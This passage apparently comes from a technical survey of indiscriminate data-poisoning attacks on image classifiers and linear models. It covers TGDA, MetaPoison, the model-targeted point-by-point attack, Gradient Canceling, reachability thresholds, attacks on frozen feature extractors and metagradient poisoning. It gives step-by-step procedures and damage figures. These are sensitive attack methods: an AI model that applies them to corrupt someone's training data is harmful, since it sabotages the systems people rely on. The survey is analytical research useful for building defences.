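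The paper claims that TGDA is at least ten times as fast as prior attacks. This is true for back-gradient, which took 16 to 29 times as long as TGDA. Improved min-max took 17 times as long as TGDA on logistic regression but only about three times as long on the convolutional network, and basic min-max was slightly faster than TGDA on all three models.

### What the 2,153 hours measure

Three per cent of 42,000 images is 1,260 poisoning points. Dividing the back-gradient times by this number gives about 77 seconds per point for logistic regression, 11 minutes for the three-layer network and 1.7 hours for the convolutional network. At 1.7 hours per point, generating one poisoned image for every clean one would take more than eight years.

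These figures assume that the fraction refers to the 42,000 images left after the split. The code page for the method, *TGDA Attack*, describes the poison as starting from that fraction of the training split, but this supports the assumption only for TGDA. If the back-gradient runs used 3% of all 60,000 images, the attack generated 1,800 points and took about 1.2 hours for each.

The time per point reflects one implementation more than back-gradient optimisation in general. Lu and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, using existing code for the back-gradient and min-max attacks. That code came from experiments on much smaller problems, so a faster implementation may be possible. They ran everything on a cluster with T4 and P100 graphics cards, which Nvidia released in 2018 and 2016. Newer cards would shorten all the times but probably wouldn't change which attacks are slowest.

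Most of the 2,153 hours come from placing the points one at a time. The CIFAR-10 results show that differentiating through training steps does not require placing them this way.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Lu and colleagues left the back-gradient attack out of the CIFAR-10 tests because it would have taken too much computation. Their main baseline was MetaPoison, a targeted attack that moves all its poisoned points at the same time, looking two training steps ahead and averaging over 24 networks. They also tried error-minimising noise, which other researchers designed for altering a whole dataset. Without poisoning, the convolutional network reached 69.44% accuracy and ResNet-18 reached 94.95%.

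| Attack, 3% poison | Convolutional network: loss | Hours | ResNet-18: loss | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 0.45 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Error-minimising noise | 0.44 | 2.2 | 0.19 | 8.4 |
| MetaPoison | 1.13 | 35 | 2.05 | 108 |
| TGDA | 4.29 | 42 | 5.54 | 162 |

The table lists a loss of 1.13 points for MetaPoison on the convolutional network, but the accuracies next to it (69.44% and 68.14%) differ by 1.30 points. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking.

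Back-gradient took 2,153 hours against a network trained on MNIST, while MetaPoison took 108 hours against ResNet-18, which is far larger. Both methods differentiate through training steps, so this is good evidence that back-gradient was slow because it places poisoned points one at a time. MetaPoison did much less damage than TGDA, and Lu and colleagues attribute this to MetaPoison's design for targeted attacks. MetaPoison also looks only two training steps ahead, which may have weakened it.

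TGDA raised ResNet-18's error rate from about 5% to 10.6% with 3% poison, which is 1,050 images if the percentage again refers to the training split. Earlier indiscriminate attacks had done much less damage to deep networks with so little poison.

Running TGDA directly on ResNet-18 was too demanding, so the researchers split the dataset into eight parts and ran the attack on each part on a separate graphics card. If the 162 hours are elapsed time, the total is about 1,300 card-hours. They don't say how many cards MetaPoison used, so the running times in the table may not be directly comparable.

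Because of the split, each run also computed its poison against a network trained on about 4,400 images. Small training sets are easier to poison, so success on each part would not guarantee success on the whole. The loss of 5.54 points was measured on a new network trained on all the parts together, so the attack did work on the complete dataset. But poison computed against the complete training set might have done more damage.

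### Signs that stronger poison exists

TGDA's results are lower bounds on the damage 3% poison can do, and several of the paper's other MNIST tests suggest the bounds are loose.

The clearest sign comes from a transfer test, in which the attacker computes the poison against one model and the victim trains another. Logistic regression lost 2.79 points of accuracy to poison computed against it, but 3.22 points to poison computed against the convolutional network. The attack on logistic regression therefore failed to find a more harmful poison that existed, even though the model is convex and the attacker knew exactly which model the victim would train.

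The same test shows what an attacker loses by not knowing the victim's model.

| Model used to compute the poison | Loss on logistic regression | Loss on three-layer network | Loss on convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

An attacker unsure of the victim's model would do best to use the convolutional network, which takes the most computation. In the 2017 experiments on spam and ransomware, linear models were the better choice. The table's results still assume that the attacker knows the victim's training data, so they are little evidence of how well an outsider would do who has to guess both the model and the data.

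The search also depends heavily on where it starts. Without the initial training that makes the attacker network copy its inputs, TGDA lowered logistic regression's accuracy by only 0.26 points instead of 2.79, and the convolutional network's by 0.41 instead of 1.11. Lu and colleagues conclude that the poison needs to resemble the clean data. But nothing in the untrained attacker network's design prevented it from reaching the same poison, and the search ended at a much weaker one. The search from the better starting point may also have ended far short of the strongest possible poison.

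Making 20 attacker updates per training step took ten times the computation and raised the loss only a little, from 2.79 to 3.06 points on logistic regression and from 1.50 to 1.71 on the three-layer network. With 20 updates and 20 training steps in each round, the losses fell to 2.57 and 1.19. The method is evidently sensitive to such settings, and the highest losses came from a setting far from the one the researchers recommend as realistic.

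Lu and colleagues included pGAN, the 2019 generator that also trains against a discriminator, only in a test of defences and gave no running time for it. Without a defence, pGAN lowered the accuracy of the three models by 2.52, 1.09 and 0.74 points. The drop on the convolutional network is two thirds of TGDA's and about eight times that of back-gradient, although pGAN never computes an outer gradient. The exact response of the victim's model may therefore matter less than the main comparison suggests.

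In the same tests, discarding the 3% of training examples with the highest loss hardly weakened TGDA against the neural networks. Sever, a defence that discards examples whose gradients stand out from the rest, reduced the drop in accuracy from 1.11 to 0.98 points on the convolutional network and from 2.79 to 2.13 points on logistic regression.

### More poison, little more damage

TGDA's running time hardly depends on the amount of poison, so Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) could also test much larger fractions, 10% and 100%, in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They also added a ResNet-34 trained on TinyImageNet. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The 3% results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are taken from the 2022 paper, so they don't independently confirm it.

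| Model and dataset | 3% poison | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 4.01 | 8.97 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 1.31 | 4.76 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 6.52 | 14.33 |

At 100%, half of the training data is poison. That is 33 times as much poison as at 3%, but it does only three to four times as much damage. ResNet-18 still classifies about 78% of the test images correctly.

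In the 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues say they want the accuracy loss to be far larger than the poisoning fraction, as seems possible in simpler settings. On ResNet-18, the loss TGDA causes is larger than the poisoning fraction at 3% but smaller at 10%. They also acknowledge that the attack still takes too much computation for deeper models and for datasets as large as ImageNet.

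## 2021 to 2023: choosing the damaged model first and finding how much poison it needs

An attacker can split the bilevel problem into two easier ones by first choosing the parameters of a model that performs badly, then finding poison that makes the victim's training end at those parameters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang attacked linear models this way with their KKT attack. Two later groups developed the idea and worked out how much poison a given set of target parameters requires.

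As in the KKT attack, an attacker who fixes the target parameters $w_d$ in advance does not need to retrain the model repeatedly or compute an inverse Hessian, because the loss gradients from the clean data and the poison only have to cancel at $w_d$. The hard part is then choosing a target that performs badly at its task and can be reached with the available poison.

### Adding one point at a time

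Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, build up the poison gradually:

1. Train the model on the clean data and the poison chosen so far.
2. Find the permitted point on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the largest amount.
3. Add that point to the poison, and repeat until the largest excess is small.

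Adding a training point on which the target model has a much lower loss than the current model moves the current model towards the target. When no such point is left, the current model does almost as well as the target on every permitted input.

In the earlier scalar example, the clean data give $w = 1$. Suppose the target is $w = 0$, and the attacker can add points with label −1 and any input between −2 and 2.

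| Points added | Trained $w$ | Input of the next point | Excess loss on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | −0.059 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 2 | 0.10 |

The third point takes $w$ slightly past the target, so the fourth pulls it back. Suya and colleagues prove that the attack converges in this way. Within $T$ rounds it produces a model for which

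$$\text{largest excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha(T) + \Delta}{\gamma\, T}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much worse the target fits the clean data than the clean model does, including the regularisation penalty, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant that depends on the target and the task. $\alpha(T)$ is the *regret*, the extra loss that the sequence of models accumulates compared with the best single model. It grows only logarithmically with $T$, so the bound shrinks towards zero. The abstract gives a slower rate of one over the square root of the number of points. A small $\Delta$ makes a target easier to reach, which supports the earlier rule of thumb that a good target has low loss on the clean data.

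The proof assumes a convex loss with bounded slopes and a strongly convex regularisation penalty, as in a regularised linear SVM or logistic regression. It also assumes that the attacker finds the best point in step 2. Standard solvers can do this for an SVM, but for logistic regression, Suya and colleagues had to use an approximate search.

The attack still trains the model once for every point, though the attacker can save time by adding several copies of each point. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, two copies per round roughly halved the running time and lowered the success rate by at most 0.7%.

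### The least poison a target needs

Suya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of points. Let $F(w)$ be the loss summed over the clean data and $\ell(z, w)$ the loss on a poisoning point $z$. If the victim's training ends at $w_d$, no other $w$ can have a lower total loss. Leaving out regularisation, the number of poisoning points must therefore be at least

$$\frac{F(w_d) - F(w)}{\max_z\,[\ell(z, w) - \ell(z, w_d)]}$$

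for every alternative $w$. The numerator is the alternative's advantage on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that a single poisoning point can do to offset it. If the advantage is 100 and each point offsets at most 2, the attacker needs at least 50 points.

In the scalar example, the strongest bound comes from alternatives very close to the target, where the ratio approaches 2.5. The attacker therefore needs at least three points to reach $w = 0$ exactly, whatever algorithm it uses. Three points with an input of 5/3 are enough, because each contributes a slope of 5/3 and together they cancel the clean slope of −5.

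For real datasets, Suya and colleagues computed the bound from the intermediate models their attack produced. The table shows the results for linear SVMs, alongside those of the KKT attack with the same number of points. The clean models were 98.9% accurate on MNIST and 98.5% accurate on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs.

| Dataset and intended error | Points used | Lower bound | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after KKT |
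|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 against 7, 5% | 1,737 | 874 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| MNIST 1 against 7, 10% | 5,458 | 3,850 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| MNIST 1 against 7, 15% | 6,192 | 4,904 | 85.9% | 82.7% |
| Dogfish, 10% | 32 | 15 | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Dogfish, 20% | 89 | 45 | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Dogfish, 30% | 169 | 83 | 71.7% | 71.8% |

On the MNIST task, with 13,007 clean images, the attacker used a poisoning fraction of 13% to reach an error of about 5%, and 48% to reach about 14%. On Dogfish, with 1,800 clean images, a poisoning fraction of 9% was enough for an error of 28%.

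On Dogfish, the bounds were about half the number of points the attack used, and on MNIST they were between half and four fifths, so a more efficient attack may exist. The gap was smaller on Adult, a dataset of people labelled by income. To make an SVM misclassify almost everyone in one low-income group, the attack used 1,866 points, and the bound was 1,667. Each bound applies to the model that the attack produced, and a different model with the same error might need fewer points.

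The two attacks did about equally well in the indiscriminate tests on SVMs. But on Adult, the KKT attack left the SVM's accuracy on the three targeted groups at between 7% and 20%, while the new attack lowered it to 0.5% or less. The KKT attack also did much worse against logistic regression, where it has to solve a non-convex problem. With 181 poisoning points on Dogfish, it left accuracy at 99.5%, while the new attack lowered it to 72.5%.

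### Gradient Canceling

Lu and colleagues applied the two-stage approach to neural networks in 2023. They first compared poisoning with *parameter corruption*, in which an attacker overwrites a model's weights directly. Changing a convolutional network's weights by 50% of their overall size, in a carefully chosen direction, lowered its accuracy on MNIST by 24.78 points. Their 2022 poisoning attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), had changed the same network's weights by 74% but lowered its accuracy by only 1.11 points. Models with much lower accuracy therefore exist close to the clean one, but TGDA did not reach them.

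They took the corrupted models as targets and looked for poison that would lead training there. Let $g$ be the average gradient of the clean data at the target, $p$ the average gradient of the poison there, and $\varepsilon$ the poisoning fraction. *Gradient Canceling* minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert g + \varepsilon p\rVert^2,$$

which is zero when the two gradients cancel. The procedure is as follows:

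1. Compute $g$ once at the target parameters.
2. Start with a random sample of clean training images as the poison, and keep their labels.
3. Compute $p$ at the target, and differentiate the objective with respect to the pixels.
4. Move all the poisoned images a little in the direction that lowers the objective.
5. If required, push pixel values back into the permitted range, and return to step 3.

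The attacker trains a new model only at the end, to measure the damage. Step 3 requires computing a second derivative but not solving a linear system. The method uses the same principle as the KKT attack but works for any differentiable loss and any number of classes.

To choose a target, Lu and colleagues corrupt a clean model by different amounts and estimate how much poison it would take to produce each corrupted version. They drop the versions that would take too much, run Gradient Canceling on the rest, and keep the one whose poison lowers validation accuracy most.

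### The reachability threshold

For some targets, a small amount of poison can't cancel the clean gradient $g$, whatever poison the attacker chooses. This is easiest to see in two-class logistic regression. If $w_d$ classifies the clean data badly but confidently, the clean data pull its parameters towards zero, because smaller parameters would make the mistakes less confident. The inner product $w_d\cdot g$ measures this pull, and the poison must pull outwards just as strongly.

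But each poisoning point has only a limited outward pull. Let $t$ be the model's score for the point, positive if the model agrees with the point's label. The outward pull is $t/(1+e^t)$. It is small when the score is near zero, and small again when the model is already confident, because the loss is then almost flat. Its maximum is about 0.278, at a score of 1.278. Even if every poisoning point pulls this hard, the attacker needs

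$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\left\{\frac{w_d\cdot g}{0.278},\; 0\right\}.$$

Computing this threshold takes one gradient on the clean data and no training. If the attacker can use inputs of any size, an amount of poison above the threshold is also enough to make the slopes cancel. If the inputs are restricted, the attacker may need more.

Lu and colleagues work through a case with three training points. The inputs −1 and 1 have a positive label, and the input 0 has a negative one. The best logistic regression has a weight of 0 and an offset of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, so it gives every input a probability of 2/3 of being positive. If the target has the same weight and twice the offset, 1.386, this probability rises to 4/5.

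- The average clean gradient for the offset is the predicted probability minus the actual share of positives, 0.800 − 0.667 = 0.133.
- The inward pull is 1.386 × 0.133 = 0.185.
- The threshold is 0.185/0.278 = 0.66.

The attacker therefore needs two poisoning points for the three clean ones. Two positive points at input 0 work, since four of the five labels are then positive and the best model predicts 4/5. When Lu and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling with a fraction of 0.52, it failed at every step size they tried. After they divided the target parameters by 1.1, the threshold fell to 0.51 and the same amount of poison succeeded.

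Dividing all the model's parameters by the same number changes how confident it is but not which class it predicts. An attacker who wants errors should therefore prefer a less confident target. For logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, halving the target parameters raised the accuracy loss from 23 to 44 points with 3% poison.

Linear regression with squared error has no such threshold if inputs and labels can take any value. A point far from the data can influence the fit as much as the attacker wants, so any fraction of poison above zero is enough.

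Xu and colleagues later used the threshold for targeted attacks. Without poisoning, they built a model that misclassifies the chosen image, then computed how much poison an attacker would need to produce that model. A higher threshold suggests that the image is harder to attack.

### What Gradient Canceling achieved

The table shows the loss of test accuracy, in percentage points, after training a new model from scratch on the clean data and the poison. The "target" column instead gives the loss from overwriting the parameters directly. The last column gives the loss from 3% poison when pixel values must stay within the range of the clean images, a setting Lu and colleagues tested only on MNIST.

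| Model and dataset | Listed threshold | Target | 3% poison | 10% | 100% | 3%, pixels in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 115% | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 11.28 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 248% | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 3.25 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 98% | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 5.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 129% | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | – |
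| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 108% | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | – |

With 3% poison, TGDA had lowered these models' accuracy by 1.1 to 5.5 points. An adapted version of gradient matching, the targeted attack from *Witches' Brew*, lowered it by 2.0 to 6.0 points.

The larger figures are unrealistic for images, because the poison contains pixel values that no clean image has. Keeping the pixels in range cuts the damage roughly in half, but the convolutional network still loses about five times as much accuracy as it did under TGDA. Sever, the defence that removes examples with unusual gradients, reduces this loss from 5.87 to 4.36 points.

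Most of the damage occurs at poison levels well below the listed thresholds. The convolutional network loses 20 of a possible 25 accuracy points at 10% poison, although its threshold is 98%. The threshold is the amount needed to reach the target model exactly, and a model that ends up some distance away can be nearly as bad.

The listed thresholds are also too high to be strict limits. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the two-class formula because it predicted the results better. The formula they prove for ten classes gives values about four times smaller, and for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet about 11 times smaller. In one of their own tests, the target was a logistic regression that TGDA had produced with 100% poison, yet its listed threshold was 233%.

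Lu and colleagues report no running times. They ran Gradient Canceling for 1,000 epochs on T4 and P100 graphics cards, the same types as in 2022. The attacker computes the gradient on the clean data only once, so if the poison is 3% the size of the clean training set, 1,000 passes over it process as many images as 30 epochs of ordinary training. Each pass also needs second derivatives, and trying several target models multiplies the work. Even so, Gradient Canceling probably takes far less computation than an attack that retrains the model for every poisoning point.

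### Why some datasets resist

Different attacks often do similar damage to the same dataset, but the damage varies enormously between datasets. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed this in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* with four attacks on linear models: the influence, KKT and min-max attacks and the point-by-point attack described above. The attacks might all have missed more damaging poison for the resistant datasets, or it might not exist. To find out, the researchers worked out the best possible attack in a simple case.

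Each example in this case is a single number. The two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and the classifier is a cut-off with one class on each side. Its weight can only be 1 or −1, which determines which side is positive. If the attacker may use inputs between $-u$ and $u$, the most damaging poison is always at the two ends of this range, with each point labelled as the class from the opposite end.

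This poison either shifts the cut-off or makes the victim's training swap the two sides. If the classes lie symmetrically around zero, the swap happens when

$$\varepsilon\,(1+u) \;\ge\; L_{\text{swapped}} - L_{\text{correct}},$$

where the right-hand side is the difference in average clean loss between the swapped and the correct classifier. Suppose the class averages are −1 and 1, the standard deviation is 1, and the attacker adds 3% poison. The clean error is 15.9%, and the difference in loss is 1.61. With inputs up to 10, the attacker can only shift the cut-off by 0.08, which raises the error by less than a tenth of a point. Once inputs beyond about 53 are allowed, the classifier swaps sides and the error jumps to 84%. If the class averages are −3 and 3 instead, the attacker needs inputs beyond about 132.

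Tasks are therefore harder to poison when the classes are far apart compared with their spread, or when the range of permitted inputs is narrow. A real linear classifier can also change the size of its weight, which this calculation leaves out.

For linear classifiers in general, Suya and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the error, using the same argument as the min-max attack. For an SVM without regularisation, it is

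$$\text{error after the attack} \;\le\; L_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,(1 + \text{range}).$$

The *range* is the distance between the highest and lowest scores that permitted inputs can get under the clean model's weights. *Separation* is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and *spread* is the standard deviation of scores within a class. Large separation and small spread reduce the clean loss.

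The table compares these quantities with the damage from the strongest of the four attacks on a linear SVM, using 3% poison and no defence.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in error, points | Separation / spread | Separation / range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 against 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 1 against 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (income) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
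| MNIST 4 against 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Both ratios are high for the three resistant datasets and very low for Enron. The clean error is a poor guide to how much damage an attack can do. Removing the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary lowered the clean error to 0.2%, but the attack still raised the error by 33.1 points.

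The upper limit is loose. If the class averages for MNIST 6 against 9 had scores of −1 and 1, the range would be about 8.3 and the poison's term in the limit would be 28%, ten times the measured increase. For Enron, the same calculation gives about 600%, which is too high to limit anything.

A test with two filters on Enron suggests that separation relative to spread matters more than the permitted range. The filters narrowed that range, which raised the ratio of separation to range from 0.01 to 0.11, close to that of MNIST 4 against 9. The ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18. The attack still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filters.

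Suya and colleagues point out that these results are correlations. For Adult, they also had to compute the ratios on correctly classified examples only, because the ratios for the whole test set did not match the increase in error. In another experiment, they trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from networks of different quality. Better features gave higher ratios and smaller increases in error, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the increase in error.

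### Poor optimisers and small budgets

An attack may do little damage because the attacker's search missed better poison or because the budget is too small for any poison to work. With these results, researchers can sometimes tell which is the case.

TGDA's search failed to find the most damaging poison for the convolutional network. Gradient Canceling did five times as much damage with the same 3% of poison and pixel values kept in range, so much more damage was possible under those limits. The KKT attack's search also failed on logistic regression. It achieved nothing on Dogfish, although the same number of points was enough to produce a 27% error.

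On MNIST 1 against 7, by contrast, a 3% budget is 390 points, but producing the SVM with an error of about 5% takes at least 874. No amount of computation or faster optimiser would let an attacker produce that model within the budget, though a different model that is equally bad might need less poison.

The choice of target can also limit the damage. With 100% poison, the convolutional network loses 23.80 points of accuracy, compared with 24.78 for the target model. More poison or a better search could add about one point at most, unless the attacker chose a less accurate target.

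A budget limit also depends on which inputs are permitted. An attacker can lower the threshold for logistic regression towards zero by making the target model less confident without changing its errors. With so little poison, each poisoned point must lie very far from the clean data to have enough effect. If inputs of any size were allowed, a tiny fraction of poison could produce a classifier with any error rate. Likewise, only the cap on values protects the toy average in the first section.

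The theory covers much less for neural networks. The lower bound on the number of poison points assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss. A network's training may settle in a worse minimum, so it could produce a model that the bound rules out. The convergence proof doesn't apply either, because a network's loss is not convex.

The reachability threshold is only a necessary condition, because it concerns the slopes of the last layer and the attacker must also cancel those of all the earlier layers. Even if all the slopes are zero at the target, that means only that training would stay there if it arrived. A new training run starts from random parameters and may end somewhere else. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, newly trained networks did lose much of their accuracy, which is good evidence that the attack can work despite this problem. But they used the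 same random seed to retrain the models for every attack, so the results don't show how much the damage depends on the starting parameters.

Each threshold also applies to only one set of parameters. Showing that 3% poison can't ruin a network would require ruling out every harmful setting of its millions of parameters, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge may be computationally infeasible.

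## 2024 to 2026: pre-trained networks, complete training runs and language models

A deep network is hard to analyse because it has millions of parameters, but this matters less when the victim downloads a trained network, freezes it and trains only the last layer, here called the *head*. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked how much damage an attacker can do by adding poisoned images to the head's training data. They assumed that the frozen network is trustworthy and that the attacker knows its parameters, the clean data and the training procedure.

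### A frozen network and a small classifier

The frozen layers $\phi$ enter the bilevel problem only as a fixed conversion from images to features:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(\phi(D_{val}), \omega^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \omega^* \in \arg\min_{\omega}\; L(\phi(D_{tr})\cup \phi(D_p),\, \omega),$$

where $\omega$ stands for the parameters of the head. If the frozen network is a ResNet-18, the inner problem is to train a linear classifier on 512 numbers per image. For ten classes it has 5,130 parameters instead of about 11 million, and its Hessian takes up about 105 megabytes instead of some 480 terabytes. With the usual loss it is also convex, so the victim's training can't settle in a minimum that the attacker failed to foresee.

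Lu and colleagues split the attack into three stages:

1. Overwrite the head's clean parameters to get a target head that classifies badly.
2. Use Gradient Canceling to find lists of 512 numbers that, added to the clean features, cancel the training slopes at the target.
3. Find images whose features match those lists.

The first two stages work almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, 3% poison (1,500 feature vectors) cut the accuracy of a head on a ResNet-18 from 89.71% to 53.10%, close to the target head's 53.00%. With a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 93.03% to 50.01%. An attacker who could submit features directly could therefore compute the poison easily and would be able to submit enough of it.

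### Turning harmful features back into images

The victim collects images, however, so the attacker needs the third stage, where the attack loses most of its effectiveness. In the feature-collision attack on single predictions, the target features come from a real photograph, so at least one image has them. Gradient Canceling generates its target features, and there may be no valid image that has them. If there is one, the attacker still has to search for it through a deep network while keeping the pixels in range and the image close to a clean one.

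One of the two methods that Lu and colleagues tried is a decoder, a network trained to turn features back into images. It gave good pictures only when it also received the intermediate outputs of the frozen network for a clean image, and then it mostly reproduced that clean image. The other method, *feature matching*, adjusts the pixels of an image $x$ to minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert \phi(x)-\zeta\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2,$$

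where $\zeta$ is a harmful list of features, $x_0$ is the clean starting image and $\beta$ sets how strongly the result must resemble it. For each $\zeta$, the attacker starts from the training image with the nearest features and keeps that image's label. The 2,000 steps for 1,500 images process as many images as 60 epochs on CIFAR-10.

The table shows the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, with 3% poison. "Limits" means that pixel values must stay in the normal range and that the attacker is penalized for moving away from the clean image.

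| Attack | ResNet-18, features from CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, features from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful features inserted directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Gradient Canceling on pixels, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient Canceling on pixels, with limits | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| TGDA with limits | 2.19 | 3.32 |
| Decoder | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Feature matching, $\beta = 0.25$ | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, oversized images removed | – | 7.21 |

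Without limits, the poison was noise with values about 100 times as large as those of clean images for the ResNet-18, and 290 times for the ResNet-50. The limits removed about nine tenths of the damage. The 21.53 points in the last column also depend on invalid images. About 12% of the poisoned images had values outside the normal range, and the loss fell to 7.21 points once Lu and colleagues discarded them. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.1 doubled the damage to the ResNet-18's head, but the images were visibly noisy and their values reached three times the normal range.

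Feature matching did more than twice as much damage to the ResNet-18's head as Gradient Canceling with limits. Both methods aim at the same constrained problem, so Gradient Canceling had missed better poison. Feature matching may have missed better poison too, or valid images with sufficiently harmful features may not exist. Lu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that such images are hard to produce, because tiny changes to an image can alter a network's features drastically. One possible explanation is that fooling a trained network only requires pushing the features across a decision boundary, whereas this attack has to match a particular point in a 512-dimensional feature space.

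They also conclude that a head is easier to poison when its task differs from the frozen network's original training data. The largest loss was on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, where 150 poisoned images lowered accuracy from 79.12% to about 64%. But the head for that task was trained on only 5,000 images, and small training sets are easier to poison whatever the task. The two networks in the table also differ in size, number of features and training method, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of changing the task.

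Freezing the pre-trained network protected it well against an attacker who alters every image. With error-minimising noise on all of CIFAR-10, a network trained from scratch reached only 19.93% accuracy. A pre-trained network reached 68.79% when the victim fine-tuned all its layers, and 82.16% when the victim trained only the head. Freezing likely helps because frozen layers cannot learn new features that respond to the noise.

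### Exact gradients through a complete training run

If the victim trains every layer, the attacker still faces the full inner problem. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, returned to differentiating through the training steps, but they did so for the full run instead of a shortened one. Their *metagradient* is the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to a choice made before training, such as the pixels of the poison.

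Their algorithm, REPLAY, applies checkpointing at several levels, saving the network's state at a few steps and training again from there to recover the others. The recomputed states are the same as the originals if the program fixes the order of the images and every other random choice. For a run of 1,000 steps, with each stretch split into ten parts, it works as follows:

1. Train from the start and save the state every 100 steps.
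2. Return to step 900, train to the end again, and save the state every ten steps.
3. Return to step 990, train the last ten steps again, and save every state.
4. Go backwards through these ten steps with the chain rule, then delete their states.
5. Do the same for steps 980 to 990, and so on back to the start, deleting each block's states when it is finished.

For a run of $T$ steps split $k$ ways at each level, Engstrom and colleagues give the costs as

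$$\text{memory} \propto k\log_k T \quad\text{and}\quad \text{training runs} = 1+\log_k T.$$

In the example, this means about 30 saved states and four training runs. The next table applies the formulas to the 20,000-step ResNet-18 run from the section on back-gradient optimisation, with 44 megabytes of parameters per state.

| Method | Saved states | Memory | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save every step | 20,000 | 880 GB | 1 |
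| REPLAY, $k = 10$ | 43 | 1.9 GB | 5.3 |
| REPLAY, $k = 2$ | 29 | 1.3 GB | 15.3 |

If the run were 50 times as long, REPLAY with $k = 10$ would need 60 saved states and seven training runs, while a complete record would fill 44 terabytes. The backward pass also takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one, because it differentiates a calculation that already contains gradients. Engstrom and colleagues add that it can't yet use the specialised software that speeds up normal training.

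### Why training must first be smooth

Once the memory problem was solved, Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of ordinary training routines were often infinite and generally useless for optimization. In the scalar example, too, the exact gradient is of little use to the attacker once a fixed step size has made training unstable. A gradient is useful only if it stays roughly the same over the distance the attacker moves the poison in one update.

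They measure this property, *metasmoothness*, by training the network three times: on the original data, on data with a small random change, and on data with twice that change. If training is smooth, a parameter that rises after the first change should rise again after the second. Each parameter counts +1 if it moves in the same direction both times and −1 if it doesn't, weighted by its overall movement. Suppose that one parameter goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.4, and another from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.4. Their overall movements are 0.4 and 0.1, so the score is

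$$\frac{0.4-0.1}{0.4+0.1} = 0.6.$$

Engstrom and colleagues compared variants of ResNet-9, a small image classifier. Training was smoother when they widened the layers, scaled down the final output, or placed the layers that normalise the network's internal values before each non-linear function instead of after it. The smoothest variants were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. The smoothness score strongly predicted how far an attacker could raise the validation loss by following the metagradient.

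### Fourteen points from a thousand images

The poisoning test used CIFAR-10, divided into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker modified 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%. At each update, the attacker computed the metagradient of the loss on a batch of validation images, then changed every pixel of the modified images by a fixed amount in the direction that raised that loss. Pixel values had to stay in the valid range, but the images did not have to resemble the originals.

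The attack lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that Engstrom and colleagues cite for a single-layer network trained on clean data. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than one point in the same test. Its inventors had reported a loss of 13.73 points on a ResNet-18 with 3% poison, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that pixel values be valid. This is plausible, since Gradient Canceling also lost most of its effect under similar limits in the experiments on frozen networks.

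The comparison may still exaggerate the advantage of metagradients, because the new attack adjusted the poison's labels as well as its pixels. It could assign mixed labels, such as 60% cat and 40% dog, whereas the original Gradient Canceling keeps the labels of the clean images. Engstrom and colleagues don't report how much damage their attack does with fixed labels.

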